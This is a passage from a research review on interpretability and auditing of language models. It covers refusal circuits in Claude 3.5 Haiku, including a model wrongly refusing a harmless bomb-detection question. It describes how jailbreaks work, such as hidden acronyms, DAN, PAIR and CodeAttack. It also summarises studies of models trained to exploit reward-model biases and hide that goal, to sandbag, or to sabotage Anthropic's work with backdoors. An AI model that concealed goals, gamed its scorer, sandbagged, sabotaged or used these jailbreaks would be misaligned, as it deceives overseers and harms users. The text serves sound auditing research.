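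The graph contained no features that seemed specific to making bombs. Features for "bomb" connected directly to the harmful-request features, and the word "make" had little influence. This led to the prediction that Haiku would still refuse if "make" were changed to "detect". Haiku did refuse the harmless request, saying it would not give advice about creating explosives, although the request was about detecting them.

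Haiku answered a short, harmless question about detecting a bomb when it was in plain words and when the word "bomb" was hidden in initials, but refused it when the word's letters were spaced out. The spacing apparently made Haiku more likely to refuse, whatever the user wanted to do with the bomb. So the joined concept can trigger a refusal, but Haiku can also refuse without it.

Chen and Lindsey speculate that spaced letters resemble jailbreaks that Haiku learned to refuse in finetuning. They found no feature for disguised text to support this, and tracing the harmful-request features back mostly led to error nodes. If they are right, the refusal depends on something a base model would have had much less reason to learn.

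With this prompt, the pressure towards coherence favoured a refusal, whereas in the jailbreak the same kind of pressure had kept Haiku going through a sentence of instructions. After Haiku had begun "I do not provide", the sentence had to continue with something it would refuse, and "creating" explosives fitted better than detecting them. When the researchers suppressed the refusal features, the sentence continued with "bomb detection", which the user had asked about.

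Chen and Lindsey also found that the text examples for some features were misleading. One feature appeared to be about making bombs, but it was also active on usernames and the bomb emoji, and it responded more strongly to a question about "bomb" as slang than to "How to make a bomb". Such mistakes matter because the account of the jailbreak depends on distinguishing features for bombs from features for making them. The intervention on the written word is better evidence than the labels, because the two kinds of feature had very different effects on what Haiku did next.

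### Which parts a base model could have shown

Ameisen and colleagues had already found similar spelling in a model without post-training. They gave their 18-layer research model the name of a fictional organisation, the National Digital Analytics Group, followed by an open bracket and an "N", and it completed the acronym with "DAG". Its graph had a separate path from each of the last three words, much as Haiku's had a path for each initial.

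In the research model, though, the paths also met in a "say DAG" feature before the output. Haiku's graph had no similar feature for "BOMB". Even such a feature might not have activated anything related to danger, because a feature that promotes a token need not represent what the word means.

Copying words from the prompt and finishing a sentence grammatically are also learned in pretraining. A base-model study could have traced both, and might have predicted that a model would have trouble changing course in the middle of a list. It could also have examined how attention links "one" to a noun that appears later. But it would not have shown that an assistant's refusal depended on making that link in time.

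The competition between continuing and refusing is much harder to study in a base model. A base model given these instructions in plain text would be unlikely to break off at the first full stop and apologise. With Human and Assistant labels it might sometimes do so, since some base models refuse harmful requests in that format. Anthropic could test this by giving Haiku's base checkpoint the same dialogue up to the full stop and measuring the probability of "However" or "I". A low probability would suggest that post-training produced most of the tendency to refuse, but it would not show whether post-training also created the attention mechanism that let the refusal begin there.

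### Other jailbreaks work differently

Lindsey and colleagues expect different jailbreaks to exploit different mechanisms, and this one was fragile even on Haiku. When they replaced one word of the phrase with another that started with the same letter, Haiku refused with high probability right after writing "To make a bomb,".

Some jailbreaks get past a refusal without hiding the topic. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) tested adversarial suffixes (strings added to a request to disrupt refusal), persuasive wording and prompt templates, and found that some of these jailbreaks left the model's representation of harm intact. In Haiku's case, however, the signs of harm were weak to begin with.

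*HARC* (2026), a paper on defending models against jailbreaks, measured harm and refusal signals while models processed the prompt and while they replied. The DAN attack, which asks the model to play a character without rules, suppressed the refusal signal but left the harm signal intact. PAIR, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, suppressed the harm signal while the refusal signal was active. CodeAttack, which presents the request as a programming task, suppressed both.

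With DAN and PAIR, both signals became strong again during the reply, but too late to change its course. Haiku's harmful-request features also became active during the reply, but it refused after one sentence. Helping a model recognise hidden words sooner might have prevented that sentence, but would do little against an attack like DAN, where the model already represents the harm.

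## How a hidden goal became tied to the assistant character

For refusals and invented answers, researchers could only infer what post-training had added to Haiku, but in the last case in the Haiku study, the trainers chose in advance what the model would learn. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues built this model for *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), as a research model rather than a public product. They gave it a goal and trained it to keep the goal secret, to test whether auditors would discover it.

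Lindsey and colleagues later traced this model's internals and found the goal tied to the Human/Assistant format. If the goal exists only in that connection, studying a base model could not reveal it. But a base model might still contain enough of the goal for an auditor to notice something odd.

### Teaching a model to exploit its scorer

Reinforcement learning often relies on a reward model, which scores replies in place of human raters. Reward models have systematic biases, and a chat model can learn to exploit them, for example by flattering users. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues created an exaggerated version of this problem by training a model to have the goal of exploiting such biases.

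The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about 52 biases in reward models, supposedly discovered in a study at Oxford. According to the documents, reward models score recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even when it makes no sense, and score replies lower if they tell people to see a doctor. The documents were ordinary text rather than dialogues, so this stage resembled continued pretraining.

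Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning then taught the model to exploit most of these biases, but the trainers held out five as a test. One was a supposed preference for poems followed by a second rhyme about the poem. The trainers never rewarded the model for adding such rhymes, yet it added them more often as it trained on the other biases. Learning a list of separate habits would not explain this increase.

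The trainers also described new biases in the prompt and attributed them either to reward models or to another source, such as an academic reviewer. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) reports that the gap between how often the model exploited the reward-model biases and the other biases grew by 11 percentage points during training. This suggests that the model's goal was to please reward models in particular, rather than to satisfy any preference it had read about.

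Finally, the trainers penalised the model for mentioning the biases. One of the 52 biases also encouraged secrecy. The documents claimed that reward models give extremely low scores to replies that admit flaws in training, so keeping the goal secret was also a way of pursuing it.

### The blind audit

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its goal, and three found it, according to Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) in *AuditBench*. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that not every team succeeded even after tens of researcher-hours.

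Some of the techniques in the original paper avoided the assistant character. In one, the model wrote the user's next message instead of a reply, and 1.2 percent of the samples revealed something about the biases. In another, it continued a passage that described the assistant in the third person, and 11.4 percent of the samples did. The model could still reveal the biases when it wrote as somebody else, even though training had made the assistant reticent about them.

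Four teams are too few to show which tools matter, and a team can't replay the game once it knows the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, published in July 2025, had AI agents play the same game repeatedly. A single agent found the goal in 13 percent of attempts, and an outer loop that ran many agents and pooled their findings raised this to 42 percent. Interpretability tools and a search tool for the training data were key to finding the goal.

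That result supports looking inside the model, but Anthropic had used this game to develop the agents, so the agents may do worse elsewhere. Searching the training data is also unusually helpful when the data include documents that describe the biases one by one. If a model picked up a goal by accident, its training data might include no such documents.

### Features that were active in every dialogue

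Lindsey and colleagues trained a CLT with 10 million features on this model, using text that included the invented documents but no dialogue. One feature represented the biases, and in that text it was active almost only where a passage mentioned the Oxford study or the biases the study described.

The table compares 100 short prompts with and without dialogue labels, for this feature and five others that seemed related to the biases. The text that activated those five was harder to interpret.

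| Feature | Active with dialogue labels | Active without them |
|---|---|---|
| Main reward-model-bias feature | 100% | 1% |
| Further feature 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Further feature 2 | 19% | 1% |
| Further feature 3 | 68% | 0% |
| Further feature 4 | 92% | 0% |
| Further feature 5 | 100% | 3% |

The one unlabelled prompt that activated the main feature asked for a poem about a rainy day in Paris, and poems are the subject of one of the biases. With labels, the feature was active in all 100 dialogues, whatever the topic. If it were inactive in as many as 3 percent of such dialogues, there would be only about a 5 percent chance of that result. The feature must be active in nearly all labelled dialogues, at least ones this short.

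The CLT was never trained on dialogue, so it may have lacked features for much of what the model represents there. If it had no feature for some dialogue signal, it might have used the nearest one, which was the feature for reward-model biases. The counts alone can't rule this out, but tests that suppress the feature can, because suppressing a general dialogue signal shouldn't selectively remove the behaviours that the documents describe.

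In the attribution graphs, the bias features get direct input from features for the Human/Assistant format. Lindsey and colleagues think finetuning most likely created this link. The model had to exploit biases in many contexts, including code, recipes and poems, and the simplest solution was to tie the whole subject of biases to the Assistant character. They describe the model as "thinking" (their quotation marks) about the biases whenever it acts as the Assistant. That goes a little further than the data, since a feature can be active in every dialogue and still affect only some replies.

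### Suppressing the features

The researchers chose three prompts on which the model behaved as expected from the documents, drew a graph for each, and then suppressed the reward-model features.

| Request | Behaviour | Status in training | Normally | With the features suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A one-line poem | A second rhyme about the poem | Held out | about 48% | about 12% |
| Top law schools | Advice to call 9-1-1 about crimes | Held out | 42% | 6% |
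| Top law schools | Advice to vote | Trained, for political topics | 56% | 0% |
| Best soup ingredient, in one word | Chocolate | Trained | "Chocolate" | "Vegetables" |

In the graph for the poem, the bias features combine with features for poetry. Together they activate features for adding something to a text that already seemed finished, and some of these promote the words "And now", which open the extra rhyme. In the law school example, the bias features combine with features related to law instead. The model lists five schools, then abruptly reminds the user to report crimes or to vote. The bias features seem to consistently push the model towards a higher score from the reward model, and the topic determines how the model tries to get it.

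The law-school figures come from 50 sampled replies in each condition. Nearly all the normal replies contained one of the two pieces of advice, but only three did after suppression. The true rate for voting could be several percent even though the sample showed zero, but the overall drop is far too large to be due to chance.

These two cases are the best evidence that the features represent a goal and not only knowledge of the documents. The trainers had never rewarded the extra rhyme or the advice to call 9-1-1, so the model could not have learned them as separate habits. Removing one set of features greatly reduced both behaviors.

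The trainers had directly rewarded the model for putting chocolate in recipes, and here the graph shows only a weak contribution from the reward-model features. Features for ordinary cooking, such as those for herbs, contributed more, promoting the word "chocolate" even though they were unrelated to it. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training had also taught the model to associate chocolate with anything involving recipes, separately from the goal.

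The weak path, through the reward-model features, could still decide the answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "chocolate" gets 2.6 points from the cooking features and 0.6 from the reward-model features, while "vegetables" gets 3.0 in total. Chocolate wins by 0.2 points, but without the reward-model features' contribution it would lose by 0.4. The actual test steered those features negatively, which goes further than removing their contribution.

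An auditor who noticed only the chocolate habit and traced it would find mostly cooking features, and could reasonably conclude that the model had a quirk but no hidden goal. The held-out behaviours reveal the goal much better, but an auditor who doesn't know the goal can't know which behaviours those are.

### What the model had before post-training

The closest thing to a base checkpoint here is the model after training on the documents but before post-training. It almost certainly contained the concept of reward-model biases, because it had learned about them from the documents, and pretraining-style text was enough for the CLT to learn a feature for that concept. A researcher studying that checkpoint could have found the feature among millions of others, but a feature for a study at Oxford would have looked no more suspicious than one for any other research.

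If finetuning linked the concept to the dialogue format, the earlier checkpoint could not have shown that the concept would become active in every conversation. But comparing formats can't show when the model acquired the link. The model might have started to associate the biases with AI assistants just from reading the documents, since they are about AI models and how developers train them. Running the same 100 labelled prompts on the earlier checkpoint would settle whether finetuning created the link.

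Work on other models gives that possibility some support. In their replication, Sheshadri and colleagues trained Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on the same documents. Before any training on biased replies, the model revealed the reward-model biases when it wrote the user's messages or continued a description of the assistant. For *AuditBench*, they wrote 40,000 documents per behaviour about a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Training on these documents was enough to make a model behave as described when a prompt identified it as PRISM-4. Training on documents can therefore change what an assistant does without any examples of the behaviour.

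However, both projects started from a chat model. Llama 3.3 70B Instruct had already learned to act as an assistant, so it could connect the documents to a character it already played. A base model might learn the same documents as facts about AI systems in general, and it might not act on them when given dialogue labels. These results suggest that a model can acquire a hidden goal without demonstrations, but not that it can do so without first becoming an assistant.

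A small forum study, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, compared an open deceptive model from Anthropic with the model it was made from. Some of the features linked to concealment were new, while others were existing language patterns that the deceptive training had amplified. The difference between concealing and confessing appeared when the study measured the assistant's replies on their own, but not when it averaged over whole conversations.

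### Did the researchers only find what they had put in?

Lindsey and colleagues knew the goal before they started, and the CLT's training data included the documents about it, so they could expect to find a feature for the Oxford study. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model would have neither advantage.

The blind audit partly answers this objection because three teams found the goal without being told what it was. But the interpretability audit in that exercise also used an SAE trained on the documents. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore tried a public SAE that had never been trained on them, built using the original Llama model and a collection of public chats. They summed each feature's activation on the assistant token across many prompts and examined the 20 features with the highest totals.

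One of the 20 features was active wherever the model exploited a bias, such as when it quoted a country's population, wrote needless decimals, recommended films or told the user to vote. It was also active on the documents. A dictionary can therefore pick up such a goal even if the data used to train it never mentioned the goal.

Hindsight is harder to rule out. In the original Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and technology, and to some text about machine learning. An auditor who read only those examples would probably have labelled it as technical content. The researchers recognised it because they had the list of biases, and they say they are unsure whether it would have helped a team without the list.

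Kocher and colleagues avoid dictionaries and compare checkpoints instead. They give the same text to the replicated model and to the Llama model it started from. For each possible next token $v$, they subtract one model's score from the other's:

$$\Delta^v(\mathbf{x}) = \ell^v_{\text{tuned}}(\mathbf{x}) - \ell^v_{\text{start}}(\mathbf{x})$$

At each position in a text, such as a random web page, the researchers note the tokens whose scores rose most, typically the top 100, and then count which tokens appear most often. The most frequent tokens included "AI", "Kotlin" (a programming language that one of the biases concerns), "chocolate" and "aluminum". Together, the frequent tokens gave clues to at least a third of the 52 biases. With Spanish or multilingual text, they included words for colours, which match a held-out bias about replies in Spanish.

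Web pages with no dialogue labels still revealed traces of the training, which bears on whether the goal can be found only in the assistant. But the model had also learned the documents as plain text, so the tokens may show only what it had read about. A model trained to warn people about these biases could produce a similar list. Someone still has to watch this model answer as the assistant to find out that it exploits them. The figure of a third also depends on matching tokens to a known list, without which "math" or "Tech" would mean little to an auditor.

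Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small set of additional weights, called an adapter, on hundreds of models with known behaviours so that each model would describe its own. They attached the adapter to the replicated hidden-goal model and asked it 100 general questions. Its answers disclosed 16 of the 52 behaviours, compared with 2 without the adapter. But none stated the goal behind all 52, which was to get high scores from reward models.

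A fuller admission appears in *Split Personality Training* (2026), in which an alternate persona comments on the assistant. In one sample reply, that persona says its reward model was biased and that it developed "a strong hidden objective to avoid discussing these topics". One sample can't show how reliable the method is. Like the third-person passages, though, it suggests that a model can disclose in another role what it hides as the assistant.

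### Searching for traits tied to the dialogue format

The features' activity in unrelated dialogues surprised Lindsey and colleagues, and it is the basis of their proposal to audit whatever is bound to the Human/Assistant format. In its simplest form, an auditor could score every feature $i$ by how much the labels matter to it:

$$d_i = P(i \text{ active} \mid \text{labels}) - P(i \text{ active} \mid \text{same text without labels})$$

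The main reward-model feature would score 0.99, and the weakest of the others 0.18. The auditor wouldn't need to know the goal and could use prompts on any topic. Studying a base model gives no comparable list, because post-training has not yet tied anything to the assistant.

But a high score alone would not be suspicious, because features for dialogue and for chatbots would also score highly, as Claude 3 Sonnet's assistant features probably would. The reward-model feature stands out because the conversations that activate it don't match its meaning in ordinary text. A question about the weather should not activate a feature for a study of reward models. Someone would have to read through the candidates to notice such mismatches, and could easily overlook a vaguely labelled feature like the one in the public SAE.

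The hidden-goal model may also be an unusually good target for this search, because its biases covered so many topics that it made sense for the goal to be active in every conversation. A goal that matters in only one kind of conversation could stay inactive in the others.

### Audits of narrower goals

Many of the 56 models in *AuditBench* have narrower goals of this sort. Each has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or giving Anthropic employees only positive feedback. Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models not to confess, then had an AI investigator try to identify the behaviour with various tools. The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of attempts when it used only ordinary chat.

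Tools that examine or alter a model's internal activity raised the investigator's average success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 percent on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations. With stronger training against confessing, they made the investigator slightly worse on both kinds. The model in the Haiku study also learned its goal from documents, so the success of that audit may give too hopeful a picture.

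None of the internal tools helped the investigator find the behaviour towards Anthropic's staff, which has a narrow trigger. On two of the models, the investigator found it in 29 of 32 attempts when it could have the models write user messages in bulk. The models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the investigator knew what to test. The SAE tool read its features from 50 general questions, and a feature that matters only when an Anthropic employee is speaking might never be active on those.

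Even a relevant feature doesn't always lead to the right answer. In models that cheat on impossible programming problems by hardcoding the expected test results, the SAE tool returned features for the format of competitive programming problems. The investigator asked generic questions about puzzles and code, and missed the cheating. *AuditBench* did not use attribution graphs or compare dialogues with plain text, so it did not directly test the approach that Lindsey and colleagues propose. But its results show that the approach's success on one model with a very broad goal may not carry over to other models.

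Deliberate underperformance on tests (sandbagging) has been even harder to detect. Kocher and colleagues note that auditors in a game built around sandbagging classified only one of five models correctly. Shenoy and colleagues later applied their adapter to the two sandbagging models from that game. These models described some form of sandbagging in 33.0 percent of their replies, against 15.8 percent for comparable models that did not sandbag. This difference is a useful signal, but the models did not describe what they were actually doing.

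A blind audit at Anthropic in January 2026 had a better result, but with an easier target. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, but did not train them to hide it. A human auditor working with an automated one distinguished all three from two harmless versions. Working alone, the automated auditor flagged only one of the three. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two but lost them when it summarised thousands of transcripts.

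The saboteurs mostly behaved normally outside Anthropic's work and some other coding tasks, so a search for traits present in every dialogue might have missed them. When given only the words "The next time I'm deployed," one saboteur continued with a plan to insert vulnerabilities and backdoors at Anthropic, but the auditor overlooked this plain-text evidence.

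## Whether other chat models and newer assistants show the same mechanisms

Outsiders can't repeat the experiments on Claude 3.5 Haiku or the hidden-goal model because Anthropic has not released the weights of either. They can run similar tests on open chat models, many of which come with their base models. Researchers can then compare the two, which the Haiku study did not do. If post-training created the mechanisms for refusing and for admitting ignorance, the comparison should show them in the chat model and not in the base model. Finding the same mechanisms in open chat models would also show that researchers did not need a closed production model to discover them.

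### One dictionary for two models

Because separately trained dictionaries don't share a list of features, Anthropic researchers introduced the crosscoder in 2024. A crosscoder takes both models' activations on the same text, at the same layer, and describes them with a single list of features. Its encoder computes one activation per feature from the two models together:

$$f_j(x) = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x) + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x) + b_j\right)$$

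Here $\mathbf{h}^{\text{base}}(x)$ and $\mathbf{h}^{\text{chat}}(x)$ are the two models' activations on the text $x$. The decoder has a separate direction for each model, so the same feature can have a large effect in one and a small effect in the other:

$$\tilde{\mathbf{h}}^{M}(x) = \mathbf{b}^{M} + \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{M}$$

Here $M$ stands for either the base or the chat model, and $\mathbf{b}^{M}$ is a constant offset.

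If only the chat model uses a feature, the base direction $\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}$ does nothing useful and training should shrink it to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

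A value of 1 means the base direction has zero length, and 0.5 means the two directions are equally long. Minder and colleagues call features above 0.9 "chat-only" and those between 0.4 and 0.6 "shared". Earlier work had found a distinct group of chat-only features and suggested that fine-tuning had introduced the concepts they represent.

### How shared features come to look exclusive

The original crosscoder limits how many features are active with an L1 penalty, which charges for each feature's activation times the lengths of its two directions:

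$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{L1}}(x) = \mu \sum_j f_j(x)\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

Minder and colleagues found two ways this penalty can make a shared feature look exclusive to the chat model. In one, called complete shrinkage, the base model uses the feature only weakly, and the penalty shrinks the feature's base-model direction to zero. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose that a feature with an activation of 1 contributes 3.0 to the chat model and 0.4 to the base model. For each model, training finds the length $d$ that minimises $(c-d)^2 + d$, where $c$ is the true contribution. The best length is $c - 0.5$, or zero if that is negative. The chat direction gets a length of 2.5 and the base direction gets zero, so $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$ equals 1 even though the base model uses the feature. The feature's contribution to the base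 model becomes part of the crosscoder's reconstruction error.

In latent decoupling, the crosscoder splits one shared concept into a chat-only feature and a base-only feature. Suppose both models represent a concept along the same direction, with length 1 and activation 3. A single shared feature incurs a penalty proportional to $3 \times (1+1) = 6$. Two separate features, each with one direction, incur the same penalty, $3 \times 1 + 3 \times 1 = 6$. The L1 penalty therefore doesn't favor the single feature, and anyone who looks only at the chat-only feature will think the concept is new.

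A BatchTopK crosscoder limits the number of active features directly. Across a batch of text, it keeps the features with the largest scaled activations, an average of $k$ per input, and sets the rest to zero. It has no separate penalty on a direction's length, so training doesn't push a short but useful base direction to zero. Splitting a concept into two features also becomes wasteful, because they take up two places instead of one.

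To check the results, Minder and colleagues ask how much a supposedly chat-only feature helps to explain the base model's activations. They find the multiple of its chat direction that fits those activations best, do the same for the chat model, and take the ratio:

$$\beta_j^{M} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\|\mathbf{h}^{M}(x_i) - \beta f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\right\|^2, \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

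If the chat model uses a concept every time the feature is active, and the base model uses it at the same strength 70 percent of the time, the ratio is 0.7. A feature exclusive to the chat model should have a ratio near zero. The researchers can also fit the feature to the base model's reconstruction error to detect shrinkage, or to its reconstruction to detect decoupling.

For each pair of models, the table gives the number of features that seemed exclusive to the later model and the share of those that this check showed were not exclusive (a ratio above 0.6).

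| Models compared | L1: exclusive | L1: false | BatchTopK: exclusive | BatchTopK: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, before and after medical training | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | – |
| A 1.5B Qwen reasoning model, before and after more reinforcement learning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | – |

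Counting the chat-only features in the L1 crosscoder for Gemma would overstate what post-training added, because about two thirds of them were misidentified as chat-only. The BatchTopK crosscoder filters more strictly and also finds more features that pass a demanding test. Of its 3,176 features with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, 301 had both ratios below 0.2, compared with 13 of the L1 crosscoder's 3,176.

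The Gemma crosscoders each had 73,728 features. In the BatchTopK version, 85 percent were shared and only 0.2 percent were chat-only, which fits the view that base models already hold most of the parts. However, the method favours shared features. A shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model reduces the total error by 1.2, so the method prefers it to a feature that reduces the error by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When Minder and colleagues removed this bias, more chat-only features appeared, but more of them also resulted from decoupling. The count of 134 is therefore a cautious estimate that depends on the cutoff and the method.

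### What the chat version of Gemma added

Minder and colleagues trained the Gemma crosscoders on the middle layer, using 100 million tokens each of web text and chat. They inspected the chat-only features of the BatchTopK version by hand and tested their guesses on prompts they wrote themselves. Several features concern the behaviours Anthropic traced in Haiku.

| What the feature responds to | Examples of its activation |
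|---|---|
| Remarks that rely on stereotypes | 47.9 on a complaint about French people, 0 on a question about building a bomb |
| Information the model can't access | 52.4 on a question about the current price of gold, 0 on what determines that price |
| Personal questions put to the model | 57.1 on "When were you scared?", 15.7 on "When are people scared?" |
| A refusal the model has just given | 44.8 after it declines to insult Swiss people, 29.1 after it declines to say where Paris is |

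Other features respond to requests for harmful instructions, sensitive content in general, false statements by the user and requests with missing information. There are also features unrelated to safety, such as those for jokes, summaries and the length of reply the user wants.

The refusal features partly resemble Haiku's. One is active on all four of the sensitive prompts the researchers tried, much as Haiku's harmful-request features cover many kinds of harm. Others respond to narrower triggers. The feature for inaccessible information is less like Haiku's "can't answer" group. Its examples involve current events and prices rather than unfamiliar people, so they are closer to the recent dates that lead the small Qwen model to decline.

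To test whether the features affect behaviour, the researchers added them to the chat model's activations while it processed the prompt "How do I make cheese?" With the feature for harmful instructions at its normal maximum, Gemma replied that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home and mentioned safety precautions. With the feature for stereotypes at five times its maximum, it warned against reducing people to stereotypes. The features can therefore start a refusal and shape its wording, but the refusals were weak, because in both cases the model went on to answer the question. The researchers steered the model only on the prompt, so it could recover as it wrote its reply.

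In a broader test, Minder and colleagues measured how much of the difference between the two models the features account for. On 512 conversations, they took the base model's middle-layer activations, added the features' contributions, and passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They compared the predictions with the ordinary chat model's using KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match. Adding every feature closed 59 percent of the gap over full replies and 78 percent over tokens two to ten. For those early tokens, the more chat-specific half of the 3,176 top-ranked features closed 50 percent of the gap, and the less specific half closed 6 percent.

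The dictionary therefore does well where a refusal or apology begins, which is the part of a reply that Anthropic traced most often in Haiku. It does worse over full replies, where the part of the chat model's activations that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part it reconstructed. Much of what chat training changed is still missing from the list of features.

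### New features, or old ones in new places?

The researchers point out that a crosscoder doesn't distinguish a feature that chat training created from an existing feature that has merely become active on different text. So although they had the base checkpoint, checked for known artefacts and showed that some of the features affect replies, these results are only tentative evidence that post-training made new representations for refusing and for recognising the limits of the model's knowledge.

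Minder and colleagues found evidence of such shifts in their L1 crosscoder. It contained 109 pairs of a chat-only and a base-only feature with nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity above 0.9). In about 60 percent of the pairs, the two features were mainly active in different contexts. Both models therefore seem to represent some of these concepts in the same way but use the representation in different contexts. The same could be true of a chat-only feature for harmful requests. The base model might represent the same thing when a pharmacist in a novel turns a customer away, but not when it reads a user's message.

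The chat template also complicates the comparison between base and chat models. About 40 percent of the chat-only features are active mainly on the template tokens that separate the user's message from the model's reply. Giving the hybrid model the chat model's activations at those tokens alone, and the base model's everywhere else, worked at least as well as adding the more chat-specific half of the features. This is good evidence that the chat model does much of the work of preparing its reply at those tokens. But little in the Gemma base model's training would have taught it what the tokens mean, and Kissane and colleagues had to alter the template before they could test a larger Gemma base model for refusals. The base model may lack an active refusal feature at these tokens because it can't interpret them.

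An independently trained crosscoder for the same two models used training data without Gemma's chat template. Only 265 of its 16,384 features (1.6 percent) were chat-only, compared with 4.3 percent in the L1 crosscoder trained on data with the template. Its smaller dictionary may explain part of the difference. A better test would train a crosscoder on dialogues in which each model gets the labels it handles best, then check whether the refusal features remain exclusive to the chat model.

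The crosscoder also covers a single layer, so it can't show whether post-training changed the connections between features. For Haiku, those connections matter most, because the explanation of invented answers depends on familiar names inhibiting a default refusal. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) comes closer to comparing circuits. Its attribution graphs show only what differs between a base model and a version trained to reason step by step. The nodes are sparse features that represent what the training changed, and they connect through the base model's own MLPs.

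The main example is the word "Wait", which a reasoning model writes in the middle of a maths problem when it stops to reconsider. The largest contributions to "Wait" came from new features that promote words of this kind. Much of these features' input came directly from the text's tokens rather than from other new features, which suggests that they rely mostly on representations the base model already had. Earlier occurrences of such words also raised the probability of "Wait", apparently because the base model's weights were repeating a pattern, as an induction head does. In this case, later training seems to have added a last step to a mechanism built in pretraining.

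This is close to what Lindsey and colleagues propose for refusals, which is that post-training connects the model's existing knowledge of harms to an apology. But the example concerns reasoning, and covers only one word in one solution. Making the same graph for the first word of a refusal, in an open base model and its chat version, would test their proposal much more directly than anything Anthropic published about Haiku.

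### What outsiders have been able to trace

Circuit tracing has spread well beyond Anthropic. A joint review by Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, from Anthropic, Decode, EleutherAI, Goodfire AI and Google DeepMind, describes several independent implementations. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme released Circuit Tracer, an open library that works with Gemma 2 2B, a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and Qwen3-4B. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, released another. By the time of the review, people had generated more than 7,000 graphs on the public website Neuronpedia.

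Many of the original findings held up on these small models. Like Haiku, Gemma 2 2B completes the sentence about the state containing Dallas by first identifying Texas, and it also has a direct shortcut to Austin. Other findings were new. Llama 3.2 1B has features that mark the end of a clause, and it uses them to interpret ambiguous fragments such as "Because the suspect changed the file". When researchers altered these features, the model continued the fragment differently. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. It found features that promote larger numbers when the starting year is close to a particular value. It also found one that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which doesn't help with the task.

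None of these examples involves an assistant refusing or admitting ignorance. They replicate the method and some of the plain-text findings, which a base-model study could also have produced. The review acknowledges that the mechanisms in small models are often less "exciting" than Haiku's. Open work has stayed with small models partly because of the model sizes and storage required. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) needs a decoder for every pair of an earlier and a later layer, so its size grows roughly with the square of the number of layers. Storing the activations of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a billion tokens takes more than 130 terabytes.

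Outside researchers ran into the limits that the original papers describe, and also found that a transcoder can preserve the information in a representation while breaking up its shape. For example, other research suggests that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them using something like trigonometry. Attribution graphs for addition show many separate features instead of a helix, each for a combination of inputs, as if the model used a lookup table. If assistants represent harmfulness or uncertainty as a continuous quantity, their graphs might likewise show a collection of narrow features.

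Researchers have since drawn attribution graphs for instruction-tuned models too. *CodeCircuit* (2026) uses Circuit Tracer on the chat version of Gemma 2 2B to predict whether the code it writes is correct. It skips prompts longer than 550 characters and keeps at most 8,192 features per graph, so it can't analyze long conversations. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* traces how the chat version of Gemma 3 4B handles images together with text. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a library for training CLTs at larger scale. The work on code and images studies skills rather than traits of the assistant, so the choice of a chat model is incidental.

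### Matching dictionaries for Gemma 3

The best public resource for comparing a base model with its assistant is Gemma Scope 2, which Google DeepMind's interpretability team released in December 2025. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) describes sparse autoencoders and transcoders for every layer of five Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* says that every autoencoder for a base model has a counterpart for the chat version. In its public post, Google DeepMind (2025) lists jailbreaks and refusal mechanisms among the behaviours the chat-model tools are meant to help study.

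McDougall and colleagues made the chat dictionaries by training the base model's dictionaries further on real user prompts and replies written by Gemma. This corrects the main weakness of the Claude 3 Sonnet study, whose dictionaries were trained on text without dialogue. It also makes comparison easy, because each entry in a chat dictionary began as the entry with the same number in the base one. Researchers can look for entries that changed their meaning or began to respond to different text.

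Starting the chat model's dictionary from the base model's features could also hide changes. The dictionary will tend to keep those features, even where training from scratch would have produced different ones. If most entries stay the same, the training method may be part of the reason. Training a second chat dictionary from a random start and comparing the two dictionaries would show how large this effect is.

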